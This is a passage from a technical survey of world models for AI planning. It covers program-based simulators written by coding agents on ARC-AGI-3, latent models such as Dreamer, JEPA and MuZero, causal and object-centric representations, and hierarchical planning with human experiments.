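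*Code World Model* describes a third arrangement, in which a coding agent keeps the state of a world in a program and a video model renders it. This could help with hidden objects, because the program can track them.

### Writing and repairing a simulator

The newest systems start without a description of the objects. Many use ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark with 25 public games of six to ten levels each. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The main score combines the number of levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with first-time human players. The human baseline is 100.

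Schema, the system from Zeng and colleagues, gives a language model tools for writing and testing a program. The program has one part that turns the coloured cells into objects, properties and relations, and another that gives the effects of actions. Schema then works in a loop:

1. It replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions, which the language model uses to revise the program.
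2. It searches inside the program for actions that reach a goal or would settle an open question. This uses up no moves in the real game.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the rest as soon as an observation differs from the prediction.

In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange because it had no rule for objects changing colour, but the key turned blue. A revision has to account for the new colour and everything that happened before.

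With the language model Claude Fable 5, Schema completed all 25 games and scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding tool. Over the games' 183 levels, it used fewer than 10,000 actions, 57% of the human players' 17,135.

Scores have risen quickly. In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported 15 completed games and a mean score of 58.12% for an early system of this kind. In August, *Twin* (2026) reported 23 completed games and a mean of 93.3%. Some of the improvement comes from better language models, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods.

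The same approach works in other unfamiliar settings. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with and without Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, it won 19 of 21 games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost without it. At maximum effort, it won all 21 games with Schema and 19 without.

MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, tests whether a system can reuse a rule long after learning it. Around its 2,600th action, Schema learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a 38-action route to the gem. Every prediction along the route was correct. By then the language model had replaced its working notes with summaries at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program.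 Schema collected 33 gems, compared with a median of 29 for the 50 best human players.

### Programs compared with notes

An agent could also describe the rules of a game in English. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Schema's program with prose, its score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model. In one level, the agent took 279 actions when it used a program to search through the possible arrangements, but 1,219 with prose because it kept reconsidering how some pieces connect.

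However, prose cannot be used to replay a history or run a search, so this comparison also removes the benefits of testing and planning. Removing the search tool alone lowered the score almost as much, to 59.2%.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated some of these factors. One agent kept a description in English, and a second also had to maintain a program. A third received regular instructions to simplify its program. A fourth also got templates and tools for checking that the program reproduced every recorded frame exactly. Their mean scores on the 25 games were:

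| Language model and effort | English | Program | With simplification | With simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings, while the agent with checks came first in all of them. This suggests that an executable format helps mainly when an agent tests what it has written. The English agent could write and run small programs, so the study has no condition without code. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

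With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the English agent completed all 183 levels and scored 95.97, at less than a third of the computing cost of the agent with checks, which scored 98.77. The games were public before that language model was released, so its training data may have included some of them. Even so, the gap between formats seems to narrow as language models improve, at least in games this small.

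### Choosing the variables

A program or a set of equations supports interventions only on the variables it includes. Suppose someone records mopping and dinner times but not dirt. In the example, mopping (X) always equals dirt (Z), so the record fits the equation Y = 3X + V perfectly. The equation correctly predicts dinner time from observed mopping, but it also predicts that making the parent mop for an extra minute will delay dinner by three minutes, when the actual delay would be one minute. Nothing in the two-variable model indicates that a third variable is missing.

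Adding Z to the list does not settle the equation for Y, because as long as X and Z always match, the record fits Y = 3X + V, Y = 3Z + V and Y = X + 2Z + V equally well. To choose between them, someone has to make the parent mop a clean floor, or already know how mopping delays dinner. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* discusses the related philosophical question of what makes a causal model "apt" for analysing causation.

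Perception then has to supply the variables' values. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) had language models write programs for four control tasks and fitted the programs' numerical constants to recorded data. The system averaged 91.8% when given exact states from the simulator, close to the 96.2% possible with the simulator itself. With only images for both fitting and planning, it scored 87.6%, compared with 85.8% for a neural world model that works from pixels. Most of the system's advantage over the neural model therefore disappeared when it had to find the objects in images.

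Bai and Xiong also found that a program can predict each next step well and still contain the wrong kind of law. Suppose a ball rolls at 100 centimetres per second. One program subtracts 1 from its speed at every step, and another multiplies its speed by 0.99. Both give 99 after one step, but after a hundred steps the first predicts that the ball has stopped, while the second predicts that it is still moving at about 37 centimetres per second. They therefore chose between programs by comparing longer predictions with data not used for fitting.

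Critics of symbolic models have long objected that people must choose the variables by hand, and the usual reply today is that language models can propose them. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes a system that writes a small probabilistic program for each new problem, such as judging the strength of athletes from the results of canoe races. To test it, researchers asked one group of people for new factors that might matter, such as one athlete having caught a stomach virus or another having just had an energy drink. The system added these factors to its programs, and its judgements were closer to other people's judgements than those of a language model working alone.

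This answers part of the objection, because nobody had to write a variable for stomach viruses in advance. But the problem mentioned the virus, so the system had to work out how a named factor would affect a race. That is easier than suspecting an unmentioned illness because a strong athlete lost. Tenenbaum also acknowledges that people wrote at least part of the code in the domains where such models predict human judgements best.

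ARC-AGI-3 is a stronger test because its games don't label objects or their properties. Schema's near-perfect score shows that language models can pick out useful objects and properties from coloured cells, but they can fail when they miss one. In one level, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. A version of Schema without step-by-step checks assumed that the stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. It needed a variable for whether each station had already been used.

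A check would have stopped the plan at the first wrong prediction. The agent would still have had to work out what was missing, which can take a long time. In one of Rodionov's runs, the agent with checks spent 1,008 actions on a first level with a human baseline of 61. Rodionov later prompted agents in trouble to consider what they may have overlooked. *OPINE-World* (2026) builds this into exploration by prioritizing errors in the program's choice of objects and properties.

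These methods work best where a missing variable soon causes a visible error and the agent can try again. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same situation and action always lead to the same result, so a single wrong prediction proves that something is missing. In a kitchen, dinner may be late for many reasons, so one unexpectedly late dinner is only weak evidence of a missing variable. Robots also have to check their own perception. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) describes a robot agent that writes down the facts of its task, the expected effect of each action and checks for when something goes wrong. The checks were reliable enough to act on only after the agent had tested them against deliberate failures. A different approach trains networks to find causal variables in raw data.

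### The four test changes

To **take another action**, the user of a planning language puts different names into an action's description, and the user of a program calls the same function with a different input. A planner can then search through long sequences of actions. If a child pushes the ball at the bucket, a program with a rule for collisions will predict that the ball stops there, but a STRIPS action that requires a clear doorway won't predict what happens.

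**Move or remove an object.** Deleting the statements about the bucket removes it if the program uses the positions of objects to work out whether the doorway is clear. If the program stores "the doorway is blocked" as a separate fact, that fact has to be deleted too. In a structural causal model, someone can set the variable "bucket in doorway" to 0, but adding a second bucket requires a new variable and changes to every equation it affects. In a program that loops over a list of objects, adding a second bucket only requires another entry in the list.

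**Change a rule.** This is the intervention these formats support best. If the program stores friction as a number, someone can set it to zero, as in a finite element model. The change affects the bucket as well as the ball if both follow the same rules for motion. *Tycho* (2026) lists the ability to inspect and edit a program directly as one advantage of such models, although each of its programs describes one game.

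A program that a language model has learned may lack the variable that an intervention needs to change. If every ball in the recorded history rolled three squares, a program with the rule "a ball rolls three squares" passes every check, but it has no friction parameter to set to zero.

Logical statements can express an absence or a generality even when nobody knows how many balls or buckets there are. Some other symbolic formats lack this ability. A PDDL problem starts from a list of all the objects, and a running simulator has to contain a definite number of buckets, just as a picture does. A probabilistic program can generate many houses with different numbers of balls and buckets and discard those that contradict what the user said. In every remaining house, the missing ball will be in another bucket.

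## Learned vector states

In a symbolic model, a user can move the ball by looking up its position and changing it. Most neural world models have no separate entry for the ball's position. They summarise the situation in a latent state, a vector of learned numbers, where information about the ball may be spread over many numbers and mixed with information about the floor and the light. Engineers choose what the network has to predict, called the training target, but not what each number represents. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, so the target largely determines which facts the state keeps, and therefore which changes the model can predict the effects of.

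### From camera image to action

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, divides a typical latent world model into four parts:

| Part | Equation | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | h(t) = H(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)) | A summary of the past, including the latest action |
| Encoder | z(t) ~ E(h(t), x(t)) | A description of the current image x(t) |
| Predictor | ẑ(t) ~ F(h(t)) | A guess at that description without the image |
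| Decoder | x̂(t) ~ D(h(t), z(t)) | A reconstruction of the image |

The sign ~ means that the network draws a value at random from a learned probability distribution. The latent state consists of h and z.

If a robot's camera takes images of 100 by 100 cells with three colour values each, the encoder might reduce the 30,000 numbers in an image to a few hundred. The memory can also hold facts the image no longer shows, such as that the ball has rolled into the bucket. To predict the effect of a push, the program enters the push into H as the action. There is no camera image of this imagined moment, so F supplies the missing description, and the program feeds it back into H along with the next action. H and F together form the dynamics model, and repeating these two steps produces a rollout. Small networks called prediction heads compute quantities such as the expected reward from each state.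 The program needs the decoder only if someone wants to see a picture.

To choose an action by search, the robot runs rollouts of many action sequences in the model, carries out the first action of the best one, and then searches again from the new situation. Engineers can instead use many rollouts in advance to train a policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action, by making the actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely. The policy acts quickly because it needs much less computation per action than search, but it suits only the goals it was trained on, while search can take up a new goal at once.

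### What the training target keeps

The Dreamer models, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, are trained to reconstruct the image from the state, which favours whatever covers many pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the training penalty is the sum of each pixel's squared error. If the state omits a ball that covers 50 pixels, and each is then wrong by 0.5, the penalty is 50 × 0.5² = 12.5. Getting the shade of a wall wrong by only 0.05 over 5,000 pixels gives the same penalty, since 5,000 × 0.05² = 12.5. A network with limited capacity may therefore encode the wall's shade precisely and omit the ball.

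A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an encoder's description of the next image instead of the image itself, so it isn't penalized for errors in details that the encoder ignores. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) points out that this target has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same description and the prediction is always right. One way to prevent this is to train the encoder first and then freeze it. Meta's model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) takes this approach, with an encoder trained on internet video and a predictor trained on 62 hours of robot recordings. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) instead trains the encoder and the dynamics together, with a penalty for redundancy among the numbers in the encoder's output.

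Neither of these two targets is clearly better. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared reconstruction with two feature-based targets inside the Dreamer framework. Their agents first explored without a task, then pursued rewards that hadn't been used to train the world model. Reconstruction generally did better when the agents saw images, but a feature-based model could match or beat it when a simulated walker received readings from its joints instead. The versions also differed in some extra components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) found that a feature-based model could match Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game on which earlier models without reconstruction had done worse.

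Sharp reconstructions are also a poor sign that a state is useful for choosing actions. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to infer a robot's action from an encoder's representations of the scene before and after it. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average action. Two encoders trained to compress and reconstruct single images produced the best reconstructions but scored −0.55 and −0.36, while V-JEPA 2, which is trained to predict missing features in videos, scored 0.40. An encoder trained to fill in missing pixels in videos scored 0.46, so learning from video may matter more than the choice between pixels and features, although the paper's full title emphasizes "prediction over reconstruction". After further training on actions, V-JEPA 2 scored higher than the pixel-trained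 video encoder, 0.84 to 0.75.

### Planning with Dreamer 4 and RoboJEPA

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game. The network first learned to compress images and predict how the compressed versions change. It then gained heads that predict rewards and imitate the players' actions. Finally, the policy trained on rollouts from the world model, which stayed fixed.

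In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning only from recordings. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find one, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and learned to imitate the same recorded players made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4 also did better when it practiced on its world model's rollouts than when it used the same world model only for imitation, with the largest gains on the hardest items, so the rollouts must have been accurate enough to teach the policy something the recordings did not.

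V-JEPA 2's successor for robots searches instead of training a policy. In Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a goal description z(goal), and the program looks for the actions that minimise the distance between this and the predicted outcome:

| ẑ(t+H) − z(goal) |

Here, H is the number of steps the program looks ahead. The program samples many action sequences, keeps those that end nearest the goal, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. With the largest model (8 billion parameters), a real robot arm succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one, and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. π0.5, a robot policy that follows written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking up and placing an object but 0% at lifting one. The two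 systems had different training and received their goals in different forms, so the comparison is only rough.

Searching among predicted vector states is much faster than generating video for every candidate action. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives about 16 seconds per action for RoboJEPA, the robot version of V-JEPA 2, and about four minutes for a comparable search with pixels. RoboJEPA is faster because it predicts each step in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model has to remove noise repeatedly. This is true even though RoboJEPA's state contains more numbers than the image. For a camera image of 240 by 320 pixels, the state is a grid of 15 by 20 vectors with 1,664 numbers each, or 499,200 numbers in total, about twice as many as the image's 230,400 colour values.

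Better prediction did not always lead to better planning. Larger models generally had lower prediction error, but on a simulated task in which the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues had trained both on two-step rollouts. When they used ten-step rollouts and added sharper images, larger models did reliably better. A model can predict the next moment well and still make small errors that add up as the arm moves around an obstacle.

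### MuZero and changed goals

In 2019 DeepMind took the choice of target to an extreme. MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, has an encoder, a dynamics model and prediction heads, but training scores it on only three quantities, at each of five steps into the future:

loss = error in reward + error in value + error in policy

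Value is expected discounted reward, and the policy is how often a search would pick each action. MuZero's state does not have to resemble the real position or contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

A state that only has to predict value can represent two situations identically even when another goal requires telling them apart. Suppose a house has a blue corridor and a green corridor, each with a reward of 8 at the far end, and the discount is 0.5 as before. Two steps from the end of either corridor, a robot has a value of 0.5² × 8 = 2 and should go forward, so the network can use the same vector for both positions without any training error. If someone then removes the reward from the green corridor, the correct values become 2 for blue and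 0 for green. Retraining the value head alone can't produce both values, because it gives identical vectors the same value, so the encoder has to learn to distinguish the corridors.

The training target allows this merging but does not force it, so a network may still keep the colour of the corridor. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well such a state works when something changes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They changed the policy and kept the goal the same.

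They first had each model predict the rewards its own agent would collect. Predictions a step or so ahead were almost exact, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, five steps in Breakout and ten in the other games. They then ran every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave badly wrong values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. A model with such errors can't guide a search to a better policy.

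MuZero normally uses its learned policy to decide which actions to explore. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the search treat all actions equally, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The learned policy had kept the search to familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

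These results don't show that value-only training is the cause, since the study included no models trained on other targets. Any learned model may be inaccurate for actions it has rarely encountered. In Go, MuZero did as well as a search using the real rules, even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. However, its learned policy guided that search too.

There is better evidence that a state trained on other targets can serve new goals. Keller and colleagues tested this in Craftax, a fast version of Crafter. Without any practice on the task, their best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on it. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best pretrained model scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Nobody gave a value-only model the same test, so the size of its disadvantage is unknown.

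### Different outcomes, same state

A state that keeps more than value can still give wrong answers about new actions. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a kitchen in which nobody ever tries to move the ball. In half of them, someone glues the ball to the floor in the first minute. After that, all the recordings look alike, so a state that omits the glue predicts every later image perfectly. If the robot then pushes the ball, whether it rolls depends on the glue, but the state is the same in both cases. Training the network on reconstruction or feature prediction doesn't penalize it for leaving out the glue.

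Recorded actions can also mislead a model. People who place a few blocks in Minecraft usually go on to build something, so a model can learn to predict a building whatever the player does next. Hafner and colleagues saw this in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, which generated large structures when a person had placed only a few blocks. The person could complete only 5 of 16 tasks in the large version of Oasis but 14 in Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's designers also did not let it use the player's assigned task as an input when making predictions. Otherwise it could have predicted a wall because the task was to build one, even if the player's actions would not produce one.

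Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, formulates the gap between observing and intervening as a proposition about latent states, and holds that only interventions or further assumptions can close it. An exact probability distribution over the true state of the world, together with the correct rules for how that state changes, would be enough for both prediction and control, but learned states only approximate such a distribution.

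Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call one version of this failure "counterfactual collapse". It occurs when two action sequences lead to different outcomes but the model predicts almost identical states for them. They attribute this to outcomes that look alike. For example, the camera image may be the same whether a robot's push hits or misses an object behind a screen. The definition therefore also covers actions that are in the training data, since a model can be trained on many examples of both pushes and still predict almost the same state for each.

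Their remedy adds a term to the training loss. From each starting point, the model runs 64 action sequences eight steps ahead, and a simulator supplies the true outcome of each, such as where the hidden object ended up. The extra loss for one rollout is

−log( S / (S + D) )

where S adds up its similarity to rollouts with the same outcome, and D its similarity to rollouts with a different outcome. If a rollout is equally close to one of each kind, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the different outcomes move apart. Most of the benefit comes from comparing rollouts that look alike but end differently.

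In a task with a partly hidden object, the success rate was 74.6%, compared with 65.1% for the best of five other models. In a maze whose corridors look the same, it rose from 67.3% to 78.9%. In a simulated kitchen, the planner chose a plan with a high predicted value but a low real value in 9.7% of failures, down from 18.4%.

However, only the new model received the simulator's outcome labels, and some of the gain may come from them. With the labels but randomly chosen comparisons, success was 68.1% and 70.6%, so the choice of comparisons matters once a model has labels. A fair test would also give the labels to the other models, but Zhou and Zhang leave that for later work. Outside a simulator, the labels would have to come from another source, such as touch sensors or object trackers.

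### Slots and causal factors

Designers can also divide the state into parts before training. An object-centric encoder describes an image with a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete to account for each region. Ideally, one slot describes the ball, another the bucket and another the background.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) combines slots with a search like MuZero's. Its model, COMET, attaches the action to every slot separately, so it can learn that a push moves the cube but not the table. It then predicts each slot's next value, taking the other slots into account. Early in training, COMET scored higher on average across eight tasks, such as pushing a cube or lifting a block, than both undivided models and other object-based ones.

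COMET also gives each slot a "causality score", but Vakhitov and colleagues caution that this measures only how relevant an object is to the decision. A slot may also mix the ball's position, colour and speed in one vector, so someone who wanted to change only the speed would not know which numbers to alter.

Causal representation learning aims to find the separate factors themselves, so that each has its own place, like a variable in a structural causal model. Recordings alone may not reveal them. Suppose the positions of the ball and the bucket along a wall, x and y, vary independently and follow the same bell curve around 0. A network could store these two numbers instead:

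u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine x and y. A model that uses u and v therefore reproduces the recordings exactly as well as one that uses x and y. But raising u by 1 while keeping v fixed moves both the ball and the bucket by about 0.71, so neither u nor v can serve as the position of the bucket.

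Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data determine the factors, apart from their order and scale. A typical theorem assumes that the image determines the value of every factor, and that the data include changes to each factor on its own. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. In the example, recordings in which someone moves only the bucket rule out u and v as the factors, because both change. The learner has to know or assume that only one factor changes in these recordings.

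These assumptions can fail in an ordinary kitchen. When the ball is under the bucket, the image does not determine the ball's position. If the bucket always carries the ball along, no recording shows the bucket moving alone. The theorems are still useful for deciding what data to collect, since a robot that moves objects one at a time comes closer to meeting their conditions than one that only watches.

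### Structure or scale

A network without slots may learn to handle objects if it has enough data and computation. The best evidence is RoboJEPA, whose state has a vector for each patch of the image but none reserved for an object. In simulation, models learned to move the gripper to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and to go around an obstacle after about 10²¹. None could push an object towards a target until about 10²², beyond which models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all began to succeed without having been told what an object is. This is a modest skill, because Zholus and colleagues counted any movement towards the target as a success.

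Built-in slots also have drawbacks. The designer has to choose the number of slots in advance, and an encoder may divide a scene badly if the scene contains spilled milk or a crumpled towel. COMET trains its slots on images from random actions and then freezes them, so later experience can't correct them.

COMET's early lead suggests that slots reduce the experience an agent needs, which is valuable when a robot has to collect its own data. But that comparison counts steps in the environment, not computation, and RoboJEPA has no version with slots. Neither study compares models with and without slots at equal compute. Together, they suggest at most that undivided models can acquire some understanding of objects at large scale, and that slots may provide it sooner.

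### The four test changes

Latent world models are built to predict what would happen if an agent took another action, and they can learn the effects of actions from relatively few examples. Dreamer 4 was trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video. When it was given the actions for only 100 of those hours, it achieved 85% of the improvement in image accuracy that the full set of actions gave. When it had actions only for the game's main world, it achieved 76% of the improvement in two other worlds that look very different. It helps that the same keys and mouse movements work in all three. MuZero's predictions suggest more caution about actions unlike any in the recordings, such as the first push of a ball that may be glued down.

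**Move or remove an object.** If someone takes the bucket away, the encoder produces a new state from the next image. A person can simulate the removal by editing the image and encoding the result, as with a video model, but this doesn't remove a hidden object from the memory. Changing the state directly requires knowing which numbers to alter. With slots, a program could replace the bucket's slot with an empty one, provided the encoder gave the bucket its own slot and the dynamics model has learned what an empty slot means.

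**Change a rule.** Changing the goal is easy if the state kept the facts that matter to the new one. RoboJEPA's user supplies a different photograph, and a Dreamer agent needs a new reward head and policy. Friction is harder to change because its effects are spread through the weights of the dynamics model. If training included many kinds of floor, the model's memory could come to represent how slippery the current floor is, since that would improve its predictions. The model could then adapt after watching a ball slide. A user who wanted the model to imagine a frictionless floor would still face the same difficulty as with a video model.

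**Stating an absence or a generality.** Unlike a picture, a vector doesn't have to represent one specific scene. A memory that approximates a probability distribution can represent that the ball is probably not in this bucket, and random draws from it can place the ball in different buckets. RoboJEPA makes only a single prediction, even when the ball could go either way. General statements are harder for both. "Every ball in the house is in some bucket" is neither an image nor an action, so a model that accepts only images and actions has no input for it.

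## Hierarchical models and planning over long horizons

A robot that plans one short action at a time soon has too many plans to check. With 4 possible actions at each of 12 steps, an exhaustive search has to try 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences. If the robot already knows two places it should pass through, one after 4 steps and one after 8, it can plan the three parts separately and try only 3 × 4⁴ = 768 sequences. Hierarchical planners reduce the search in this way, with a higher level that chooses intermediate goals, or subgoals, and a lower level that works out the actions to reach them.

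The calculation assumes that the subgoals are good and reachable. If no four actions lead from the first subgoal to the second, the search fails even when another route exists. If both are reachable but out of the way, the robot takes a longer route than necessary. The planner also has to find the subgoals. With ten candidates for each, it could search from the start and from all twenty candidates, which takes 21 × 256 = 5,376 sequences. That is still about 3,000 times fewer than the full search, but it only helps if the candidates include a good pair.

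Counting sequences overstates the work of planning without levels when many sequences lead to the same place, because a program can keep track of where it has already been. The search may still have to cover every place. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an environment with a billion places. A single-level search needs on the order of a billion units of time and memory. With nine levels, each grouping the one below by tens, a planner needs about 10 + 9 = 19 units to find its first moves, and can work out the rest on the way.

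### How prediction errors build up

Long plans also suffer from inaccurate predictions. In a rollout, the dynamics model starts each prediction from the previous one, including its error. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a single latent space*, use a standard limit on the error e after h + 1 steps:

e(h+1) ≤ k · e(h) + ε

Here ε is the largest new error the model can make in one step, and k is the most by which one step can magnify an existing error. Suppose ε is 1 centimetre. If k = 1, the error after 16 steps is at most 16 centimetres. If k = 1.2, the limit is about 87 centimetres. Errors might grow this way when a tiny difference in a ball's path decides whether it hits the bucket. If k = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

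A model that predicts two seconds ahead in one step avoids building on errors in earlier predictions, but its single prediction is harder to get right. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared predicting in one long step with predicting in a series of short steps, using recordings of robot arms. The short-step model, which needed up to 16 steps to reach two seconds, was more accurate up to one second ahead. The long-step model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds. This supports using long steps to choose a route and short steps to follow it.

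### Options and abstract states

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described a general form of long step called an option. An option has a condition for starting, a rule for choosing actions and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "go to the hall" can start anywhere in the kitchen and runs until the robot is in the hall. To plan with it, the robot only needs to predict where the option will end, how long it will take and what reward it will collect.

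A planner can also group states, for instance by treating every position in the kitchen as "in the kitchen". The grouping is safe if states in the same group lead to the same rewards and the same groups. For any two states s₁ and s₂ in a group, every action a and every group G:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

R is the expected reward, and P is the probability that the next state is in G. A grouping that meets this condition is a bisimulation. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of grouping views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, while ignoring the wallpaper.

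Whether a grouping is safe depends on the available actions. A robot next to the kitchen door can leave in one step, but a robot by the window can't, so "in the kitchen" isn't a safe grouping for single steps. It is safe for the option "go to the hall" if that option works from everywhere in the kitchen and the time it takes doesn't matter.

A change to the environment can make a safe grouping of states unsafe. Suppose a robot with a key is at one of four locked doors, A, B, C and D, in order around a circular hall. It can use the key or walk to the next door. The key opens every door, and entering any room earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The planner can treat all four positions as one state, "at a door", because using the key always leads into a room and walking always leads to another door.

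Someone then replaces the locks on C and D, so the key opens only A and B. If the planner keeps the old group and averages over the doors, it predicts a 50% chance that the key will work on the first try and a 75% chance that it will work within two tries at the same door. In fact, the result depends only on the door, so a second try at the same door never helps.

Splitting the group into doors that open and doors that don't is not enough. Walking from A leads to B, which opens, but walking from B leads to C, which doesn't, so A and B need separate groups. C and D do too, so the planner still has to track all four positions. If someone had replaced the locks on B and D instead, two groups would have been enough, because the doors would alternate between opening and not opening.

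Small differences within a group may be tolerable. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an approximate version of the condition, in which rewards and probabilities may differ by up to a fixed amount. A lock that jams once in a hundred tries would pass a loose version of this test, but the new locks on C and D would not. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that every grouping that meets the strict condition also meets a weaker one designed for hierarchical reinforcement learning, and that some groupings meet only the weaker one. A grouping that fails the strict test therefore needs checking, but it may still be useful for planning.

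### How people simplify problems

People often leave details out when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose which details to include by weighing how much each improves the plan against the effort of considering it:

value of a simplification = value of the resulting plan in the real task − number of details included

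In the mazes, each step subtracted 1 point and each detail was an obstacle, so including an obstacle was worthwhile if planning without it would have lost more than 1 point.

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The theory predicted their ratings. Another experiment, with 78 people, used obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it, and the theory also predicted which obstacles people remembered. The theory still helped explain participants' answers after Ho and colleagues took into account two groups who had not planned: 88 people who only looked at the same patterns and 80 who followed a marked path.

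The experiments do not explain how people find a good simplification. To calculate the theory's predictions, a program made a plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. People presumably use a method that takes less computation. A poor simplification can go unnoticed until someone acts on it. In an example from the paper, a person plans to pull a coffee table across a living room without thinking about the couch, and then backs into the couch.

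Tomov and colleagues tested whether people group places together in addition to leaving out details. In their first experiment, 87 people learned to travel between ten subway stations connected in a ring, without seeing a map. To encourage them to group the stations as 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, many of the practice trips went from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, or from 10 to 7. The test was a trip from 6 to 1, which takes five stops in either direction. Going through 5 crosses one boundary between groups, and going through 7 crosses two. Fifty-eight of the 87 people set off towards 5.

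The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through 7 one stop shorter. After similar training, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route. Some of them may not have learned the layout, so a later experiment kept the whole map on the screen. This time 52 of 119 people chose the longer route, compared with 21 of 90 and 22 of 88 in two control groups that had practised random trips.

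Another possible explanation is that practising the trip from 4 to 6 linked stations 5 and 6 in memory. In an experiment with 127 people, practice trips designed to separate 5 from 6 led 75 of them to set off towards 7 instead. That result is borderline (p = 0.05), but further training towards the original groups reversed the trend. The experiments are good evidence that people's past tasks affect how they divide up an environment, but weaker evidence that the groups help. People whose training encouraged useful groups did no better than the controls, although with only nine stations there was little planning effort to save.

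### H-JEPA

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) introduced a hierarchical version of the JEPA models. AMI Labs, a company chaired by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, released it in October 2026. Each level has its own encoder, latent states and dynamics model. In the simulated tasks, one prediction at the lowest level covers five time steps, and each level above covers twice as many as the one below, so a third-level prediction covers 20. Planning at the upper levels uses macro-actions, each of which summarises the actions below it in four numbers, rather than individual movements.

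Planning starts at the top:

1. The encoders describe the current image and an image of the goal at every level.
2. The top level searches for macro-actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below.
3. Each lower level searches for actions that reach its subgoal, and passes its own first predicted state down as the next subgoal.
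4. The lowest level produces movements. The robot carries out some of them, looks again and replans.

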